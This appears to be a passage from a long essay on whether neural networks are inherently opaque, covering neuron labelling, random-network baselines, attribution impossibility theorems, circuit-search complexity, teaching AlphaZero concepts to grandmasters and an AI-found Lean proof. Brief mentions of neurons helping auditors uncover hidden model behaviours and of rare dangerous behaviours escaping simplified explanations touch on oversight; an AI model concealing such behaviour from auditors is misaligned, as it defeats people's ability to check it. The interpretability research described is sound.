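Researchers outside Goodfire have also found that neurons are more orderly than they seemed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is the Gospel of John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

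Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search and help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better than the neurons at detecting harmful text, much as the linear probe had outperformed the sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's experiment.

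Yet a label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Engineers might label every neuron in a bank's loan network and find that "moved recently" and "changed jobs recently" are both active for an applicant. They couldn't tell from the labels whether each neuron raises the risk estimate separately, whether only the combination does, or whether a third neuron cancels both. To find out, they would have to trace the circuit that connects the neurons.

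The connections between layers may be harder to read than the neurons. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create so much noise that the network would probably lose more by correcting the errors than it gained.

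If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if the connections between them are still tangled. Those connections would be hard to interpret because parts that share a crowded channel can have strong connections that do nothing useful, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone with perfect labels and a full wiring diagram could mistake such a connection for a mechanism.

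Several critics of the essay made a similar point. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall situation.

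Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible, because Cammarata is estimating how many neuron poles have a main job and Hilton is describing the workings of the whole model. Neither number is a precise measurement, and nobody has the agreed way to count a model's workings that Hilton's would require. But Hilton is right to distinguish the two, since "most neurons are readable" is a much smaller claim than "we understand the model". Potts's criticism seems too harsh after the companion paper, which tested parts of the hunch quantitatively. Making neurons easier to label makes one of the underlying problems easier, although it may not have been the hardest one.

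Cammarata has conceded much of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability products, and customers are more likely to buy them if they believe that networks can be interpreted. This is a reason to give extra weight to tests by outsiders.

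*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire texts, questions whether they serve the field's original purpose, which it describes as explaining, and if possible anticipating, harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A simplified model whose average loss is only slightly higher may still behave differently from the original in such situations. If only one passage in 10,000 triggers a dangerous behaviour, a simplification could remove that behaviour completely and barely change the average loss.

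### If the tangle was a misreading

The cat-and-car neuron always supported the limit view less than it seemed to. Researchers who believed in superposition thought neurons were the wrong unit of study and built tools to find a better one, so they were treating the tangle as an obstacle they could remove. If Cammarata is right, there was less of a tangle than they thought.

The episode does lend some support to the view that opacity is temporary. Researchers had attributed a neuron's apparent incoherence to the network, but much of it came from a misleading picture and from looking for the wrong kind of concept. In InceptionV1's deep layers, a design flaw added to the confusion. All three problems had ordinary remedies. Other signs of inherent opacity may also turn out to depend on the tools of the time, which is a good reason not to infer a permanent limit from a neuron that nobody can label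 yet.

But the argument from size is almost unaffected. Lillicrap and Kording's version depends on how many facts a network stores, not on whether single neurons are incoherent. The follow-up's figures are consistent with this argument, since larger models use more neurons for each token. A defender of the limit view can accept all of Cammarata's labels and still say that there are too many for a person to combine.

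Both sides also have reason to be careful with the new interpretation. Some of the field's leading researchers misinterpreted a single neuron for years, partly because superposition was such a satisfying explanation. The V shape is also satisfying, but anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can test its predictions, including on pictures that contain neither cats nor cars.

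## Explanations that also fit random networks

Researchers can check an explanation of a trained network by applying the same method to an untrained network with random weights. If the method finds meaningful-looking parts there too, finding them is not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists many methods that have failed this check. It argues that they fail because the evidence researchers collect about a network often fits several incompatible explanations.

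If an explanation fits random networks as well as trained ones, researchers have made less progress in reducing opacity than the explanation suggests. And if no amount of evidence could single out one explanation, some opacity might be permanent.

### The salmon in the scanner

The paper's title refers to a brain-scanning experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The fish came from a market, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) recounts that the researchers asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to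 respond to the emotions.

Such a scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, and software tests each cube for activity that correlates with the pictures. If each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, a brain with no activity will produce about 130 false alarms. Researchers can avoid this by making the test stricter as the number of cubes grows. Bennett told Live Science that the aim was to persuade the minority who skipped this correction to use it.

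### What a random network can do

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the scores form a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and others, who found that such maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. A map that mostly traces the outline of a dog, for example, will look sensible whatever the network has learned.

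Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found seemingly interpretable features in language models with random weights. This can happen because text is full of patterns, and a random network preserves some of them. A feature that is active whenever the word "wedding" appears is easy to label, but it need not reflect anything the model has learned about weddings.

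Méloux and colleagues ran their own experiments with probes, the simple classifiers that had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. They trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used 1,000 sentences and tested the probes only on sentences left out of training. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, which could suggest that the whole model represents sentiment.

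The researchers then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained the same probes on each version. No layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random versions. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so the average over a sentence contains traces of which words were in it. The probe can learn from the labelled examples that the traces of "dreadful" usually mean a bad review, so it can detect sentiment even when the network supplies only information about which words were present.

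The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so a stricter test would have removed the false result. The random versions of BERT do contain information about the reviews, so a stricter comparison with guessing would not reveal the mistake, and the researchers had to compare the trained network with something else.

The experiment also doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random versions grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have found it significant. In a second experiment, the researchers trained probes to label words by part of speech. BERT's middle layers did beat the random versions, but by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

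A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, another small language model, represents where places are. The probes predicted latitude and longitude from the model's activity on place names. This time the researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each word, and randomised only the layers that follow. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the normal spread among the random versions.

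The model had learned some geography in its layers, but much of what the probes found was already in the embeddings. A researcher who compared the last layer's probe results only with chance would have credited the layers with far too much. The comparison with random networks helped correct the explanation, but it still left some learned geography to explain.

### Two correct explanations of one network

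A question is identifiable if complete evidence would single out one answer. Many questions about networks are not identifiable. For example, suppose a bank's network flags a joint loan application when exactly one of the two applicants has signed it. The network could check that at least one applicant has signed and rule out the case where both have. Or it could check separately whether only the first has signed and whether only the second has.

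| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Now suppose the network contains both routes and raises the flag if either gives a positive result. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. One engineer keeps only the "but not both" route, finds that every answer is still right, and concludes that this is how the network works. Another keeps only the "A without B, or B without A" route and also finds that every answer is right. They can't choose between the circuits by size, because each uses two units for intermediate results and one to combine them.

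The engineers settle it with a different experiment. They take an application that nobody has signed and force the "but not both" route to give a yes. The network raises the flag, which would not happen if that route played no part. Forcing the other route to give a yes also raises the flag. The right explanation is that the network has two routes and either is enough to raise the flag.

Méloux and colleagues prove the same point for an even simpler network, which copies one yes/no input along two paths and outputs yes if either copy is yes. If researchers only switch off what lies outside a circuit, each path alone fits perfectly, and so do both together. If they also force single units on and off, only both paths together fit. But Méloux and colleagues knew in advance which units to force. In a large network, a backup path may be active only in certain contexts, and finding the experiments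 that reveal it is an open problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tried two common strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with a candidate algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both produced multiple incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and many circuits remained after they kept only the smallest accurate ones. The number of circuits can grow very quickly with network size. If a network had two interchangeable routes at each of 20 steps, more than a million equally small circuits would pass the switching-off test.

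To look for a candidate algorithm in a network, a researcher has to translate patterns of activity into the algorithm's steps. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof by Denis Sutter and others that existing methods of this kind can, in general, find a match even in a random network. If the translation is complicated enough, the match may come from the translation instead of the network, just as a person with a complicated enough codebook can decode any message from any text.

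None of this gives much support to the limit view. A superhuman AI missing the same evidence would be just as uncertain as a person, so the uncertainty does not come from the limits of human minds. The bank's engineers end up knowing everything about their network, and they cannot say which of the two routes is the real one only because there is no single real route. A harder case would be a large network in which two explanations predicted different future outputs and no feasible experiment could show which was right. Researchers would then not know something important, although better experiments might still help.

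### What attribution scores leave out

Other results concern particular methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular kinds of score can reveal almost nothing about how a model behaves near a given input. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The scores for one input add up to the difference between the model's output for it and a reference output.
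- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.
- The range of possible models is broad enough to include some with awkward shapes.

Under these assumptions, any score can occur with any local pattern of behaviour in some model. For example, suppose income is the only input that affects a loan applicant's estimated risk, the reference income is $50,000 and the applicant earns $30,000. Two networks each estimate the risk at 20 percent for the reference income and 30 percent for the applicant. Since the scores have to add up to the difference between these estimates, both networks give the applicant's income a score of 10 points.

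In one network, the risk rises steadily as income falls, so earning another $1,000 would lower the applicant's risk by half a point. In the other, the risk climbs to 40 percent as income falls to $35,000, then drops to 30 percent at $30,000, so earning another $1,000 would raise the applicant's risk by two points. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a pay rise would help, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test based on such scores alone can do no better than guessing.

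The theorem is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that misleading networks exist but not that training often produces them. For such networks, the score cannot give even a rough answer, because it does not reveal the direction of the effect. This limit applies to anyone who has only the score. Anyone who can run the network can enter an income of $31,000 and see what happens. The theorem therefore justifies distrust of certain explanations of decisions, but it is weak evidence that people cannot understand the network.

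A newer theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), shows that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a bank's model uses income and monthly spending, which nearly always rise and fall together. One network may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on spending. A faithful ranking must put income first for one and spending first for the other, so it changes if the bank retrains its model and gets the other network.

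The paper assumes only that equally good models disagree about which input matters more. Any investigator would face the conflict, but it disappears if the bank reports a tie or admits that the ranking applies to only one version of its model. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even when a network has a circuit that a person could understand, finding it may take too long. Suppose a loan network refuses an applicant when all 200 warning units are on. Each warning unit switches on if at least one neuron connected to it is on, and for this applicant all 300 neurons in the layer below are on. An engineer wants to find the smallest group of those neurons that would keep every warning unit on.

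Checking one group takes a single run of the network, but there are about 1.4 × 10^18 groups of ten neurons. Trying them all at a million checks per second would take about 44,000 years. The search is a form of a classic problem called set cover. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for solving every case of set cover would give fast methods for all the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts think that P and NP differ, in which case no fast method can solve every case of set cover.

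In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham applied this kind of analysis to many questions that researchers ask about circuits. They studied plain layered networks, like the one in the loan example. Many of the questions are intractable in the worst case, and many of those are intractable even to approximate. They also found more modest questions that computers can answer quickly.

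These results depend on P differing from NP, which nobody has proved. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* listed the question in November 2026 among the problems that AI had not solved. Some of the results also rely on a separate conjecture, that determining whether a crowd contains a given number of people who all know each other is as hard as experts believe. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that, under this conjecture, the search is unmanageable for many questions even when the circuit is small, such as ten neurons in a network of a billion.

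The evidence for that conjecture weakened in October 2026. One reason to believe it had been the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n on/off switches must be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It held that every method takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero, so the time required multiplies with each added switch. OpenAI announced a method faster than the hypothesis allowed, and an internal Claude model found the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

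*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the results derived from the hypothesis are not automatically false. They have lost their proof, but some may still be true for other reasons. The hypothesis implied that nobody could greatly improve on trying out the possible groups of acquaintances, and whether anyone can is now an open question again. Results that assume only that P differs from NP are as well supported as before, because the new method for 3-SAT is still far too slow to show that P equals NP. The theorems about attribution scores and rankings don't depend on either assumption.

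The refutation will not help anyone find circuits in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's method starts to differ from trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131,071 switches and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

The circuit results are weak evidence for the limit view, even if P and NP differ. They concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be easier. Engineers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit. In the loan example, they could start with the neuron that keeps the most warning units on, then repeatedly add whichever neuron covers the most remaining units. This takes a fraction of a second, and the resulting group is never more than about six times the minimum size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham show that many other questions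 lack such a shortcut, but again only in the worst case.

The difficulty also lies in the search, which would be slow for an AI system as well as for a person. Once someone has found a ten-neuron circuit, by luck or by years of computing, an engineer may understand it in an afternoon. To support the view that opacity is an inherent limit, a result would have to show that people could not understand some explanations even if they were given them. The fate of the 1999 hypothesis is also a reason not to treat a conjecture about computing as proof that anything will remain opaque.

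### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which has to beat stated alternatives. The simplest test uses random networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to a number of randomised versions, score each explanation in the same way, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random versions)

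If 3 of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low value means a network with no training would rarely have done so well. Twenty random versions can be enough to bring p below 0.05, the usual threshold in many sciences, so the test need not take much computation. For a large model, researchers can randomise a single block of layers or shuffle the labels instead of training anything again. These comparisons test different things, so Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which one they used.

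Beating a random network is an easy test for an explanation to pass. A drug that beats a placebo probably works, but the trial doesn't show how. In the example of the two signatures, both engineers' explanations would pass, because a random network would hardly ever flag the right applications. To discover the second route, the engineers would have to test their explanations against each other. The Dallas circuit passed a harder test of this kind, because swapping Texas for California ruled out the rival explanation that the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

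Some researchers would say that the failures come from particular methods, and that better methods will fix them without any statistical framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe flexibility, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. They also answer engineers who judge explanations only by their usefulness, arguing that a test of usefulness can produce a false success too if nobody checks how well a random network would have done.

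Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has limits. It is not meant for exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for ideas to test. It also lets researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow and how to measure errors, so they could make choices that favour the explanation they prefer. Méloux and colleagues ask only that researchers disclose these choices.

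The same choices could make the dispute between the temporary view and the limit view easier to test. Méloux and colleagues use the term *residual risk* for the average error of the best explanation of an allowed kind. They also cite studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. Suppose researchers allow only rules with up to five conditions, and the best such rule gives the wrong answer for 8 percent of a bank's loan applicants. They can reduce that error only by allowing longer rules or by finding a new vocabulary in which five conditions can express more. The limit view predicts that, for large networks, substantial error will remain in every vocabulary a person could learn. Researchers can't try every vocabulary, but they can measure whether the error keeps falling as they invent new ones.

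## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

People could better describe what a network has learned if they learned new concepts from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this, using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

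### Finding an idea that nobody has named

AlphaZero's network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses both to explore how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. As in a linear probe, the weighted sum of those numbers measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a concept that people don't yet know.

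The researchers used AlphaZero's preferences instead of labels. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with several worse lines it had explored. They looked for weights that score the preferred line higher at every move, and chose the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. For example, if the preferred line gives White's pieces more freedom to move, weights that measure freedom of movement would meet this condition. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the preferred line has to score lower. To focus on advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

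This produced many concepts, including some that people already knew and some that fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues first filtered out the concepts they couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

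The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's positions. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

A concept that passes the novelty filter can still be closely related to familiar ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. AlphaZero therefore represents chess in a less alien way than Fazi's general argument suggests, and the grandmasters could draw on much of what they already knew.

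One of the puzzles illustrates a surviving concept. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This takes two moves instead of one, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White soon gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this trades nine points for six, yet White stands better, though White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

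### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase they attempted about four puzzles per concept. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
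|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, but they call the study only a proof of concept. A cruder test also suggests caution, because at least eight of the ten concept scores that changed would have risen about one time in 18 if rises and falls had been equally likely. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases, and with only four per concept, the harder ones could easily have ended up in the first phase.

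The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the answers tend to be quiet, strange-looking moves and start looking for those. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with world champions, who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. They did have a control for the AI student, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions in the same way, though it would be hard to recruit one because there are so few players at this level.

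If the grandmasters learned only to look for stranger moves, they learned something useful from AlphaZero, but not the 13 specific concepts. The experiment would then provide little evidence about whether people can learn a particular idea that researchers have found in a network.

### Playing the move and stating the idea

A person can use an idea without being able to state it, much as native speakers follow grammar rules they couldn't write down. The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any concept, because the method does not produce one. Schut and colleagues wrote their own description of the concept behind the bishop puzzle, roughly that it exploits tactical weaknesses for long-term aims, and warned that this might not capture the whole idea. They also acknowledge that the puzzle's similarity to another one for the same concept may not be immediately clear.

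The grandmasters could often give reasons for a single move. One explained that a queen move in the second puzzle stops an enemy knight from reaching a strong square and protects a pawn. But a player could understand that explanation without knowing what connects the move to the bishop puzzle.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores also measure how well the grandmasters could predict the program. By that standard, they moved a little closer to a working explanation of its play. They did not learn which parts of the network produce the moves, or how altering those parts would change its choices.

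The experiment gives some evidence that people can learn part of what AlphaZero knows and they do not, but it can't show how much, because the researchers' teachability filter deliberately removed concepts that their AI student could not learn. The 97.6 percent is also not an estimate of how much people cannot understand, because some of the rejected concepts were probably useless and the student that failed to learn them was a program. People might find some of those concepts easy, or struggle with others that the program learned quickly. The researchers also searched only for concepts that a simple weighted sum can detect.

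The result therefore counts against a sweeping version of the limit view, that people can't be taught anything a superhuman system has discovered for itself. It hardly affects the argument from finite minds, which concerns everything a network contains. A player could learn 13 concepts, or 1,300, and still be unable to explain AlphaZero completely.

### Teaching where there are no puzzles

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-authored the study, has shifted her interpretability work towards teaching people what networks have learned. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an account of this work in an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Kim draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", meaning what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. World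 champions were suitable students because they were more likely than beginners to be able to grasp new chess ideas.

Huckins is cautious about extending the method to science, which has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. The researchers could also skip verbal explanations because chess players do not need to justify the right move. Scientists usually have to explain their methods to their peers, and a physicist would probably not be satisfied with only getting better at guessing a network's answers.

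Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks, according to Newsroom America.

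Krenn's remedy could fail if a solution doesn't divide into chunks that make sense separately, or if people understand every chunk and still don't see why the whole works. Mathematicians encountered a version of this problem in November 2026.

### Checking, shortening and understanding a proof

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

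Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted it. Two further tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that Alpöge therefore could not have worded the hypothesis to suit the proof. One of the checking programs needed less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). A person spending ten seconds on each line would need more than 20 years of full-time work.

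On 25 November a much shorter version appeared in lsernau's repository *grh-lean*. It has about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed the checks too. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in about five weeks. But they could read every line without understanding the proof, and shortening a proof can make it harder to follow if it removes helpful intermediate steps.

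To understand the proof, mathematicians need to know which ideas do the work and why. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts, which in simplified form are:

1. A difficult estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can rise above their expected values.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push these sums over the limit, so there are no zeros there.
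3. Any zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Anyone can follow this outline in a minute, but almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. On the same day, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood the proof.

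Failing to understand the proof for two days is no evidence of a permanent limit, especially since the proof became more than 200 times shorter within a week. The outline and the unfinished guide suggest that mathematicians can break this proof into the manageable chunks Krenn hopes for. It is still unclear whether they can do the same with the estimate, or whether it depends on thousands of steps with no unifying idea.

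### Whether people know a theorem they cannot check

Philosophers have discussed unreadable proofs since 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases. A computer took more than a month to verify them, and nobody could check all of its work by hand.

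Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly an experimental science. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reconstructs his argument as follows. Belief in the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results. This is a claim about a piece of equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate, and people can support it only by observation. Tymoczko concluded that people do know the theorem, but only in the way they know the results of an experiment.

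The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed, and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing how good her memory is, and her paper cites the step rather than her recollection of it. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. At any moment they could in principle say which case it was checking and how. They would have to stop trusting it if they learned of a malfunction, but they did not need to prove beforehand that there was none.

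Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument but point out that it fails for neural networks. Suppose mathematicians train a network to recognise whether four colours are enough for a map, and it has never made a mistake. If it classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable, they have good reason to believe the four colour theorem, but only because of the network's record. Nobody knows what procedure the network followed, so the mathematicians cannot treat its work as an extension of their own reasoning.

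Duede and Davey propose having the network write out a proof and checking it with a program that people understand. The program verifies that each step follows a standard rule of logic, as a person would. People can then know the theorem by reasoning alone, even if the network is completely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. The Riemann proof, which came two years after their proposal, fits it almost exactly.

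Tymoczko's side could reply that the Lean community behaved like experimenters. It ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, much as a laboratory repeats a measurement with different instruments. Duede and Davey accept that people must test a computer to establish that it can carry out their reasoning, so they can answer that the tests show the checker works, while the proof is still the reason to believe the theorem. Their answer is plausible, but it depends on people understanding the checker, which is much easier than understanding Claude.

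Both sides agree that people can know a theorem without following its proof.

### Understanding the product and understanding the AI

Even if mathematicians eventually understood every idea in the Riemann proof, they would still not know how Claude found it. The proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", where x is the size of the numbers under study and each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that surprising length. A mathematician who masters the proof will be able to explain why the length works, but researchers would have to investigate the model itself to find out what led Claude to it.

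The AlphaZero study comes closer to joining the two kinds of understanding, because the researchers took the concepts from inside the network. But the grandmasters learned about chess, not about the network. One of them could become very good at the bishop manoeuvre without knowing that it corresponds to weights in the network's 19th layer or any other.

In mathematics, people can often use an AI's proof without understanding the AI, because they can check the proof separately. Few AI systems supply anything comparable. A bank's loan network outputs an estimate of risk without a proof, like the network that merely approves the 1,834 maps. The bank can compare the network's past estimates with what borrowers later did, but someone has to look at how the network works to find out whether the next estimate rests on a good reason.

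## A pneumonia model that doctors could read

A bank that wants reasons for its risk estimates could use an interpretable model, one built so that people can read its workings directly, instead of an opaque network. Some researchers therefore take a third position, that opacity is often a design choice. If a readable model works equally well, it matters much less whether anyone could understand the opaque one. The best-known case for this position comes from medicine.

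### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another system learned readable if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

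Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that relied on the rule to send such patients home would have denied them the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

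The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they had trained on the same data. They were probably right, though nobody could check by reading the networks' weights. The researchers knew how to correct this error, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more about errors they had not noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network would then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression over the networks because it gives each fact about a patient a single weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

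### Adding up the risks

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 facts each. Their model gives every patient a risk score, which is the sum of a baseline, one contribution from each fact, and contributions from ten pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at each contribution as a graph. A standard formula turns the score into a probability of death:

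probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The example patient is 86 and has asthma and a very high fever. The baseline and age figures below come from the paper, which puts the fever's contribution at one point or more. The asthma figure is invented for illustration, and all other contributions are set to zero.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
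| Asthma | −0.40 |
| Total | −1.247 |

The total corresponds to a predicted 22 percent risk of death. If a doctor sets the asthma contribution to zero, the predicted risk rises to 30 percent, or to 39 percent if the doctor sets it to +0.40. The rest of the model stays the same.

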